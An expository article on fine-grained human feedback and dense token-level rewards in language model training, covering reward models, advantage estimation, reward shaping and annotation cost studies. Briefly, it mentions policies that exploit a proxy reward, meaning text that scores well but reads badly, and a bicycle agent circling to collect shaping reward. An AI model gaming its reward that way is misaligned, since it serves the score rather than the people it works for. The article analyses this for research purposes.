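# Fine-grained human feedback as dense reward in language model training

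## Whole-response scores and feedback on marked spans

Fine-grained human feedback is human judgement of parts of a language model's answer. An annotator marks the phrase or sentence that is wrong and usually notes the kind of fault. Dense reward is reward that a training algorithm receives at many points in an answer instead of only at the end. The two often appear together, because a mark on a sentence converts easily into a penalty at that sentence, but either can exist without the other. Most training on human judgements uses neither, because people judge complete answers and the algorithm receives one number per answer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts token-level feedback among the alternatives that researchers have pursued less, and says that it provides a richer learning signal but makes data collection more complicated.

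### Learning from comparisons

A language model produces text one token at a time; a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes the prompt and whatever it has written so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and draws one. The drawn token joins the text and the next step begins. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the step probabilities:

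$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, the policy is the rule for choosing the next action. For a language model, the actions are tokens and the policy is the model itself.

A model trained only on web text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, the untuned Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then other politicians, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave only the name and the dates in office. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one part of that further training.

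OpenAI set the standard recipe in 2022 with its model InstructGPT. Developers first fine-tune the model on sample questions with good answers. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, on the choices. In the last step, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last step. The reward model saves labour by standing in for people, so they need to judge less often (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

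Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 0.88. Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A score is meaningful only relative to the scores of competing answers. Lambert also warns that the chosen answer is often incorrect and merely better than the rejected one, which matters for factual errors.

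### From one number to an update for every token

The reward model usually scores an answer only once it is complete. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the reward $r_t$ in this usual setup as the reward model's score if $t$ is the last token, and zero at every other token.

In practice, training also subtracts a small KL penalty from the reward for each token $y_t$, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty is $\beta\log\big(\pi(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\big)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting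 point can find text that scores well but reads badly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave the penalty out.

A single number at the end has to become an update for hundreds of tokens. Working out which of them deserve the praise or the blame is the problem of credit assignment, and the usual solution needs four quantities. Reward-to-go is the sum of the rewards from a given token to the end of the answer:

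$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k$$

Textbook reinforcement learning shrinks later rewards by a discount factor. RLHF almost never does, since the score belongs to the answer as a whole and there is no reason to count early tokens for less. The value model is another network, often as large as a language model itself, that forecasts the reward-to-go from the text so far:

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t\mid s_t\,]$$

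The advantage is the gap between what came and what the value model expected:

$$A_t=G_t-V(s_t)$$

The policy gradient then uses the advantage to scale the update for each token:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the model's parameters to make token $y_t$ more likely. A positive advantage moves them that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most early RLHF work, also limits how much any one batch of answers can change the policy.

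If we ignore the KL penalty, putting the whole reward at the end makes the reward-to-go, the total reward still ahead, the same at every token. Any difference in advantage between tokens must then come from the value model. In an example from Lambert, an answer receives a reward of 0.73 and the value model's forecasts rise from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last, so the advantage shrinks from 0.28 to zero. Several popular algorithms don't use a value model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for instance, samples a number of answers to one prompt, compares each answer's score with the group average, and gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

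Some methods skip this machinery altogether. They start from preference pairs, that is, two answers to one prompt with one labelled better, and train the policy on the pairs directly. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

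DPO training widens the gap in log-probability between the chosen answer and the rejected one, each measured relative to the starting model. It needs no separate reward model, value model or new answers during training, but it does not solve credit assignment. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so within a pair the loss gives every token the same weight, pushing log-probabilities up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one.

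### An answer with one false sentence

Suppose a user asks a model for a few facts about Australia's capital, and the model writes: "Canberra is the capital of Australia. The city was founded in 1788. Parliament moved there from Melbourne in 1927." Only the second sentence is false. Sydney was founded in 1788, and Canberra in 1913.

An annotator who compares this answer with one that consists only of the word "Canberra" may well choose the longer one, and the false date then counts as part of the preferred answer. If the other answer is full and correct, this one loses, and its two true sentences count as part of the rejected answer. The recorded choice doesn't show in either case whether the date decided the comparison, or whether the annotator even noticed it.

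Whole-response scores can be used to locate the error, but only by statistical inference from a lot of data, whereas a mark on the second sentence gives the location directly. With enough comparisons, a reward model can learn that answers with wrong dates tend to lose. With enough scored answers, a value model can learn to lower its forecast once "1788" appears, which removes most of the penalty from the third sentence. The first sentence still shares the penalty in this one sample, because its reward-to-go includes everything that comes later. That effect is removed only by averaging over many answers with the same opening.

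### The anatomy of a mark

Wu and colleagues define a mark as three numbers: an error category, the position of the span's first token, and the position of its last. Annotators choose the boundaries freely, so in the Canberra answer one person might mark "1788", another "founded in 1788", and a third the full sentence. For training, Wu and colleagues replace these spans with segments that a rule fixes in advance (a sentence, or a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons). A segment counts as faulty if any marked span overlaps it, so all three Canberra marks have the same effect.

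"Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training" sorts errors into three categories: irrelevance, repetition or incoherence; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and incomplete information. A missing fact has no location in the answer, so the third category applies only to the answer as a whole. Annotators were asked to point instead to the sentences in the source passages that contained the missing information.

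In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight what they liked as well as what they disliked. Their scheme also differs from that of Wu and colleagues in how to interpret unmarked text. Wu and colleagues asked for every error, so training treats an unmarked sentence as error-free. CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask for a complete list, and they point out that an annotator may well agree with a criticism that only another annotator wrote down, so it would be a mistake to treat unmarked text in this kind of data as approved.

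Annotators can also give reasons that are more detailed than categories. CH-Wang and colleagues gave their annotators checkboxes for 20 things to like and 19 to dislike, with space for a free-text comment. Translation assessors commonly distinguish minor from major errors, but the three numbers Wu and colleagues use don't record severity, so a date that is wrong by a day counts as much as one that is wrong by 125 years.

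Among the older forms of feedback, a rating puts the whole answer on a scale, say three out of five for the Canberra text, and a ranking puts it above or below another answer. Rankings sometimes also record the strength of the preference, but this detail may be discarded before training. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which annotators used an eight-point scale and the developers then reduced it to a binary choice for reward model training. Neither a rating nor a ranking shows where in the answer a fault is. A correction does, at least implicitly. If an editor replaces 1788 with 1913, the difference between the two texts shows where the fault was, and it also supplies the right answer, which a mark does not. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that editing by hand puts a heavy mental load on people and is hard to scale, so they ask people only to mark spans and explain their marks,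 and leave the rewriting to the model.

### Information, placement and objective

When a developer replaces whole-response scores with marks, three things usually change together: the information people give the developer, the points in the answer at which the algorithm receives reward, and the quantity that training maximises. The Canberra answer shows how these can change separately. Suppose each sentence without a factual error earns +1 and each sentence with one earns −1, and ignore the KL penalty.

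| Source and use of the reward | End of sentence 1 | End of sentence 2 | End of sentence 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 0 | 0 | $R$ | $R$ |
| Marks, added up and given at the end | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Marks, given sentence by sentence | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| The same, with errors counted three times | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |

The second row adds information to the first and also changes the objective, replacing a prediction of what people would choose with a count of clean and faulty sentences. The count has its own bias toward length, since ten true sentences score higher than two even when the reader wanted two. The third row keeps the same marks and total as the second but gives the algorithm the penalty where the error is. The fourth row keeps the information and placement of the third but changes the objective, so that an answer with two true sentences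 and one false one is no longer worth writing.

Rewards can be placed within a response without anyone marking spans. In an experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues ran an existing toxicity classifier after each sentence and rewarded the sentence by how much the toxicity score fell. The sum of these rewards over an answer is the score before the first sentence minus the score after the last. Since all answers to a prompt share the same starting score, the total without discounting ranks them exactly as a single score at the end would. Running the classifier on unfinished text produces extra scores but no new human judgements.

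The objective can also be changed on its own, with a sizable effect. In Wu and colleagues' work on question answering, the reward is a weighted sum over the three error categories. They lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 without changing the other two weights, the marks, the reward models or the points at which reward was given. The average answer became nearly 50% longer, more factual and more complete, but less relevant.

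The main comparison in that work is between training on error marks and training on preferences, which differ in the type of feedback, the placement of rewards, and the training goal. One policy learned from error marks, with rewards at the ends of segments and a weighted sum of three categories as its goal. The other learned from pairwise choices, with one reward at the end and predicted preference as its goal. A better result for the first policy is evidence for the three differences combined, and further experiments are needed to separate their effects.

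## Theory: from a marked span to token rewards and credit

Theory can separate these differences, as experiments can. Once a rule turns marks into token rewards, placement and objective have exact definitions, so we can prove which changes to the reward alter the goal of training and which alter only how fast a policy reaches it.

### The conversion formula

During reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers that no annotator has seen, so a model has to predict where an annotator would have put the marks. Wu and colleagues train one reward model for each error category and combine the scores. The reward model for category $k$ works on an answer divided into $L_k$ segments and gives segment $j$ the score $R_k(x,y,j)$. If $T^k_j$ is the position of that segment's last token and $w_k$ is the weight of the category, the reward at token $t$ is

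$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T^k_j)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, so each score counts only at the token that ends its segment. The last term, the KL penalty, is the only one that applies to every token. Segments can differ between categories. Relevance is scored after every piece of a sentence, factuality after every sentence, and completeness once, at the end. Standard RLHF is the special case with one category and one segment.

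In their main question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues gave relevance a weight of 0.3, factuality 0.5 and completeness 0.3. The relevance and factuality models score a clean segment +1 and a faulty one −1. The Canberra answer has no commas, so if all its sentences are relevant, each true sentence ends with a reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the false one with 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, before the KL penalty. The last token also receives 0.3 times the completeness score. A false sentence therefore lowers the reward by 1 compared with a true one, but by only 0.2 compared with leaving the sentence out.

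### Placement inside a marked span

Nothing forces a developer to put the score on the last token. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, put it on every token of the marked span: +1 on each token of a praised span, −1 on each token of a criticised one, and 0 elsewhere. They also define an update that skips reward-to-go and uses the mark itself, here $d_t$, as the weight on that token's log-probability gradient:

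$$g=\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose an annotator marks all of "The city was founded in 1788" as false. The comparison of placements below counts each word as one token and ignores the rest of the answer.

| | The | city | was | founded | in | 1788 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the last token: reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Penalty on the last token: reward-to-go | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
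| Penalty on every token: reward | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Penalty on every token: reward-to-go | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Mark as direct weight on the log-probability | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If every token in a marked span is penalized, the total penalty grows with the length of the span. For the same mistake, an answer loses one point if the annotator marks only "1788", three if they mark "founded in 1788", and six if they mark the whole sentence. The rule of Wu and colleagues gives −1 in each case. A developer can keep the penalty on every token and still get equal totals by dividing it by the number of tokens in the span.

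Division does not fix the other oddity in the table, which is that "The" has six times as much penalty ahead of it as "1788", the wrong word. "The" is penalized only because "1788" came five words later. Reward-to-go omits all rewards before the current token, which is safe only if that token could not have influenced them. When a later word triggers penalties on earlier ones, most of the penalty is therefore missing from the later word's reward-to-go. Placing the reward on a segment's last token avoids this within the segment. A mild version can remain between segments, because the reward models of Wu and colleagues read the complete answer before scoring any part of it, so a repetition in sentence four can in principle lower the score of sentence one.

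Direct weighting treats all six words alike and ignores the rest of the answer. Wang and colleagues use it in the formal definition of their method. In training, however, they use the marks as rewards and compute advantages with a value model, so later marks also affect the advantages of earlier tokens.

### Credit in the Canberra answer

For simplicity, the rest of this section treats each sentence as a single step, so the Canberra answer earns +1, −1 and +1. Suppose each of the policy's sentences has a 75% chance of being true, regardless of what came before it, and there is no discount or KL penalty. The expected reward is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per sentence. This is close to the value in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where the factuality model passed 73.5% of the starting policy's sentences on the development set, which works out to 0.47 per sentence.

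A policy that writes three sentences then has an expected total reward of 1.5. This answer's total is 1. If the algorithm receives only the total and subtracts a baseline that depends only on the prompt, every sentence gets a credit of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, including the two true ones.

With the rewards at the ends of the sentences, the reward-to-go is 1 at the first sentence, 0 at the second and 1 at the third. The value model predicts 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 at those points, so the differences are −0.5, −1.0 and +0.5. The third sentence now gets credit and the false second sentence gets more blame than before, but the first sentence is still blamed for what followed it.

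A one-step advantage removes that as well. It counts the reward for the current step and then lets the value model stand in for the rest of the answer:

$$u_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 in this example. The first sentence gets 1 + 1.0 − 1.5 = +0.5, the second −1 + 0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5, and the third 1 + 0 − 0.5 = +0.5.

| Method | Sentence 1 (true) | Sentence 2 (false) | Sentence 3 (true) |
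|---|---|---|---|
| Total minus a baseline for the prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward-to-go minus value | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| One-step advantage | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The PPO training in both works uses a blend of the last two rows called generalized advantage estimation. It adds up one-step advantages with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ at each step:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,u_k$$

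Without a discount, $\lambda=0$ gives the one-step advantage and $\lambda=1$ gives reward-to-go minus value. Lower values of $\lambda$ reduce the noise that later sentences add to the credit for earlier ones, but they depend more on the value model, so its errors bias the estimate. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the method, treats bias as worse than noise. More samples reduce noise, but a biased estimate can keep an algorithm from converging, or lead it to a poor solution, no matter how many samples it gets.

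### The same credit from a single reward at the end

The table seems to favour dense reward partly because its first row combines a reward at the end with a baseline that does not depend on the answer. The baseline alone causes the −0.5 on every sentence. If the algorithm received the total of 1 at the end and used a perfect value model, the numbers would be different.

A value model that forecasts the final total has to include the points the answer has already earned. It forecasts 1.5 before the first sentence, 1 + 1.0 = 2.0 after the true first sentence, and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 after the false second sentence. The one-step advantages are 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5 for the first sentence, 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5 for the second and 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for the third, the same as with dense reward. Reward-to-go minus value is also the same, at −0.5, −1.0 and +0.5.

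So moving a known set of rewards from the end of the answer to the ends of its sentences doesn't help a perfect learner. Real value models are far from perfect, and the placement changes what they have to learn. With dense reward, the value model in this example has to output 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5, depending on how many sentences remain. With the reward at the end, it has to detect that 1788 is the wrong year, and it has to learn to detect such errors from totals that mix the effects of all the sentences. Dense placement leaves the fact-checking to a reward model trained on marks made for that purpose. Fact-checking is hard to learn even from those marks. The factuality model of Wu and colleagues, which had the source passages in its input, classified 77.8% of sentences correctly.

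If the value model misses the error, the error adds noise to the credit that other sentences receive. A reward of ±1 that averages 0.5 has a variance of 0.75. In an answer of twenty sentences, the summed reward of the other nineteen has a standard deviation of about 3.8, while turning one sentence from false to true changes the total by only 2. An algorithm that uses only totals needs many answers to average out that noise. A one-step advantage with accurate values has a standard deviation of about 0.9, regardless of the answer's length.

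The effect of moving rewards from the end of an answer to the middle also depends on the algorithm. Basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the move leaves the updates unchanged.

### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

Adding rewards along the way is called reward shaping, and reinforcement learning researchers learned early that it can go wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a system to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the reward on every lap.

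The standard remedy comes from the paper that Klassen's slides explain. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and let the extra reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ be the change in potential:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The potential can be any function of the state. If it increases closer to the goal, riding towards the goal earns points and riding away loses them, so without a discount a full circle earns nothing overall. Ng and colleagues proved that every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

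For text the proof takes a few lines. Take $\gamma=1$, let $s_1$ be the prompt and let $s_{T+1}$ be the state after the answer has ended. The extra rewards over the whole answer are

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A sum that collapses like this is said to telescope. If the potential of the end state is zero, what remains is $-\Phi(s_1)$, which depends on the prompt and on nothing the policy writes. Every answer to that prompt gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of answers stays as it was.

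For text, whether extra token rewards preserve the goal depends entirely on the condition on the end state. Unlike a bicycle, which can return to a place it has been before, an answer only grows, so each unfinished text has exactly one history. Any token reward can therefore be written as a change in potential, where the potential is the sum of the extra rewards so far. The extra rewards preserve the goal if and only if that sum ends at the same number for every complete answer to the prompt.

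Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the task. For text one does know more, since writing a token always appends that token. Course notes titled *Reward Shaping* point out that the converse assumes the transition dynamics are complete. So a reward outside the safe class does not have to do harm in language model training, but someone has to check how it changes the total reward.

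The two placements of the Canberra marks fit the theorem. If the potential is the points earned so far, it is 0 at the prompt, 1 after the first sentence, 0 after the second, and 0 by rule at the end, so it changes by +1, −1 and 0. Placing the sum of the marks at the end gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and adding the changes in potential gives the dense rewards, +1, −1 and +1. This also explains why a perfect value model gave identical credit in both placements. Klassen notes that, for any policy, shaping subtracts a state's potential from both the state's value and the value of each action in it. The advantage is the difference between these two values, so it does not change.

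When shaping leaves the goal and the true advantages unchanged, the only thing it can help is learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this precise for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same corrections after the same experience as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its estimates. With nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions, the two also behave identically. Klassen observes that the best potential would be the optimal value function, because the learner would then have nothing left to learn about values. A misleading potential gives the learner poor starting estimates, which Wiewiora warns can make learning very slow.

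His proof covers estimates stored in a table, so it may not hold exactly for a neural value model that generalises from one text to another. Even so, good intermediate scores reduce how much the value model has to learn, and poor ones increase it.

### The detoxification reward as a potential

The toxicity experiment of Wu and colleagues is a clean case of shaping, apparently without having been planned as one. Let $\tau_j$ be the classifier's toxicity score, between 0 and 1, for the first $j$ sentences together. The single reward for a complete text of $L$ sentences is $1-\tau_L$, and without a discount the sentence rewards add up to

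$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}(\tau_{j-1}-\tau_j)=\tau_0-\tau_L=(1-\tau_L)-(1-\tau_0)$$

The last bracketed term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In Ng and colleagues' terms, the potential of an unfinished text is $1-\tau_j$, the reward it would receive if it ended there.

If a text's toxicity score rises from 0 to 0.6 after a sentence that quotes an insult, then falls to 0.2 after a sentence that condemns it, the two sentences receive rewards of −0.6 and +0.4. These add up to −0.2, the negative of the finished text's toxicity score. If the classifier scored each sentence in isolation, the second sentence could not offset any of the penalty on the first, and the objective would be different.

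If the discount factor $\gamma$ were below 1, the plain differences would no longer telescope, and early toxicity would be penalized more than late toxicity. The safe form would then multiply the new potential by $\gamma$.

The theory predicts that training with the dense reward should be faster and aim at the same optimum. Wu and colleagues did find that toxicity fell in fewer training steps. However, the full objective also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they set its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the dense one to bring both runs to a similar level of fluency. The toxicity part of the two objectives is identical up to a constant, but the KL penalty is weighted three times as heavily with the single reward.

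### Paying by the sentence

A reward of +1 for each correct sentence and −1 for each faulty one has no such guarantee. It fails the test above when added to a preference score, because its total depends on how many sentences the policy writes. More often it replaces the preference score, and the policy is then trained toward a new goal.

The more often the policy is right, the more such a count favours longer answers. If a sentence is true with probability $p$, it adds $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, so another sentence raises the expected score whenever it is more likely true than false. Ten sentences with two errors score 6, while two flawless sentences score 2. If errors count three times, as in the last row of the earlier Canberra table, the average becomes $p-3(1-p)=4p-3$ and the break-even point moves to 75%, so setting the penalty also means deciding how long the answers should be. Dividing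 the total by the number of sentences removes the reward for adding more, but this isn't neutral about length either, because the policy can then earn a perfect score with one safe sentence.

With Wu and colleagues' weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality, a relevant sentence with no commas has a positive expected reward if it has more than a 20% chance of being true. The relevance reward limits added text in this system. Only 51.4% of the starting policy's sub-sentences passed the relevance model, so an average extra sub-sentence added almost no relevance reward, while an average extra sentence added 0.5 × 0.47, or about 0.24, in factuality reward.

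Their experiments removing one reward model at a time are consistent with this arithmetic. The average answer length on the development set was 102 with all three reward models. Without the relevance model it rose to 179, and the policy copied long stretches of the source passages. Without the factuality model it fell to 78. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding each sentence, since the completeness model also favours answers that contain more information. Removing the completeness model, though, only reduced the length to 94.

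Rewarding every token of a praised span creates the same incentive within the span. Under the +1 rule of Wang and colleagues, a praised twelve-token phrase receives three times the reward of a praised four-token phrase, even if the extra eight tokens add nothing. The KL penalty weakly counteracts this, because each additional token increases it on average.

### A claim that token rewards count 2.8 times as much

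Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for dense placement that has nothing to do with the information in the marks. They compare two answers whose token rewards differ by $\Delta r_k$ at token $k$. With the rewards in place, they write the difference in advantage at token $t$ as

$$\Delta A_t^{\text{dense}}=\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\Delta r_k$$

With the same rewards moved to the end, they write it as

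$$\Delta A_t^{\text{end}}=(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\Delta r_k$$

A difference that arises 20 tokens before the end therefore has $(\gamma\lambda)^{-20}$ times as much weight in the dense case. At $\gamma\lambda=0.95$, this factor is $0.95^{-20}\approx 2.8$. Wang and colleagues conclude that token-level feedback is nearly three times as effective for early credit assignment.

The algebra is right for a single difference, but it ignores changes in the value model. Wang and colleagues hold the value functions constant "for simplicity" and add that the general case is similar. The general case is different because moving rewards to the end changes what the value model has to predict. In the Canberra answer, the value after the first sentence went from 1.0 to 2.0. With accurate values, the one-step advantages are the same under both placements, and the algorithm adds them up with the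 same weights. At $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the three Canberra sentences get about −0.47, −1.03 and +0.50 whether the reward is dense or comes at the end, so the factor is 1.

The size of the factor also depends on $\lambda$, which the developer chooses. Wu and colleagues searched over values of $\lambda$ separately for each kind of reward, and in both tasks they chose 0.99 for the single reward and 0.95 for the dense one. At 0.99, the factor over 20 tokens is 1.2. At $\gamma\lambda=1$, the factor is 1 and the two formulas above are identical. If the 0.95 came from $\gamma$ instead of $\lambda$, the objective itself would weight early rewards more heavily, so moving the rewards would change it.

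The argument partly holds at the start of training, when the value model has learned almost nothing. If it outputs the same number everywhere, a reward at the end reaches early tokens only through the shrinking weights, as the formulas describe. Even then, a larger weight doesn't make the credit more accurate, because it magnifies wrong marks as much as right ones. And when the differences between two answers have mixed signs, the dense formula does not always give the larger result. The sounder argument for dense placement is that value models can have trouble learning, but it does not yield a fixed number.

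### Words that lead to a later error

Direct weighting credits each token only with its own reward, so it ignores how each word in an answer constrains the words that follow.

Suppose the policy gets only one founding date in ten right. A typical sentence has an expected reward of 0.5, but this falls to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 once the policy has written "The city was founded in". Most of the loss therefore occurs before any year appears. With an accurate value model, the fall of 1.3 gives those words negative advantages, and the policy learns to start a different sentence, perhaps the one about Parliament.

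If an annotator marks only "1788" and each token receives only its own mark, the words "was founded in" get a weight of zero. Training makes 1788 less likely in that position and other years more likely, but most of those are also wrong. The policy may try many wrong years before it produces 1913, and this feedback never trains it to leave the date out.

A wider mark helps a little. If the annotator marks the whole sentence, "was founded in" shares the penalty. But the word that led to the error may lie outside any reasonable mark. Opening an answer with "Two dates matter in the history of Canberra" commits the model to giving two dates, and no annotator would mark that sentence as false. Reward-to-go sends part of a later penalty back to the opening, along with a lot of noise from unrelated sentences. $\lambda$ controls the same tradeoff between noise and how far back a penalty reaches.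 Direct weighting is at the short-reach extreme, without even a value model to pass the effect of later penalties back to earlier tokens.

### Tokens or steps

*Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (He and Li, 2026) argues for dividing credit among whole reasoning steps. Its setting differs from marked text in that the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. He and Li measure a step's credit directly by having the model finish the problem many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. The credit is the success rate from after the step minus the success rate from before it. This estimates the one-step advantage from the end reward alone, using repeated sampling instead of a learned value model.

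The same procedure would work for single tokens, and the credits of the tokens in a step would add up to the credit of the step, by the telescoping sum again. The trouble is the cost. To tell with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ whether a difference $\Delta$ in success rates is positive or negative, it is enough to sample

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

continuations from each of the two points. Suppose a step raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. At $\alpha=0.05$ the formula asks for about 740 continuations. If the step has ten tokens and each contributes one point, the same certainty about a single token takes about 74,000. In general, a step whose effect spreads evenly over $m$ tokens needs $m^2$ times as many continuations per token. There are also $m$ times as many tokens as steps to evaluate, so the total cost rises by a factor of $m^3$, which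 is 1,000 in this example.

The formula gives a number of continuations that is sufficient and often more than necessary. Steps need many continuations too. In their main analysis, He and Li used 128 per point, for 30,000 steps written by a small model. By their formula, 128 continuations determine the sign of a single step's effect only if the step changes the success rate by at least about 24 percentage points. Smaller effects show up reliably only in averages over many steps.

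The factor of $m^2$ depends on the effect being diffuse, and He and Li acknowledge that it may not be, since a few decisive tokens may account for most of the credit. With a wrong date, for example, the value falls when the policy commits to giving a year, falls again or recovers at the year itself, and hardly moves elsewhere in the sentence. Looking at single tokens here loses little precision and locates the credit much more sharply. An argument that drifts off the question over three sentences is closer to the diffuse case.

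The argument about computation also applies only to credit estimated by sampling. An annotator can mark "1788" without sampling any continuations. He and Li also object that token boundaries depend on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces, and not on the meaning. This objection applies to marks as much as to samples. Different tokenizers can split "indivisible" into different numbers of pieces, and a conjunction such as "but" can have separate tokens for its capitalised form or for the form with a comma attached. Tokenization doesn't affect credit for the complete step, which depends only on the text before the step and the text after it.

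A penalty on every token of a span adds up with the number of tokens, so the total depends on the tokenizer as well as the length of the span. If one tokenizer keeps "1788" whole and another splits it into "17" and "88", a penalty of one point per token subtracts one point under the first and two under the second, while a score at the end of the sentence is the same under both.

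## Studies of annotators: time, agreement and blind spots

People have to make the marks that the theory takes as given. An annotator reads the answer, finds the errors, and decides where each one begins and ends. For training, it matters how long this work takes and whether another annotator would have made the same marks.

### What marking costs

Marking an error is much quicker than correcting it. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten annotators, most of them translation students, worked through machine translations of TED talks from English into German. Each annotator received 100 sentences to mark, 100 to correct, and 100 for which they could choose either method. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The estimated difference was 42 seconds per sentence after adjusting for annotator, talk and sentence length, which implies roughly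 10 seconds for marking and 50 for correcting.

The gap in clicks and keystrokes was wider, at 0.03 per character for marking and 0.6 for correcting. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that marks need "several orders of magnitude" less effort, which is more than they measured, since a factor of 20 is slightly over one order of magnitude and a factor of five is less than one. When annotators could choose, they marked 61.9% of the sentences, but 60% of the annotators said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting. Many corrected when words were missing or in the wrong order, and marked when single words were wrong.

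In question answering, the usual alternative to marking answers is comparing them. The crowdworkers of Wu and colleagues spent about six minutes per question on either task and earned an average of $1.65 per question. For marking, a worker annotated one answer, pointed out information in the source passages that the answer lacked, and rewrote the answer, while for comparison a worker judged all six pairs among four answers. Marking therefore took about four times as long per answer, but that time includes the rewrite, which Wu and colleagues later used to train the completeness model. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

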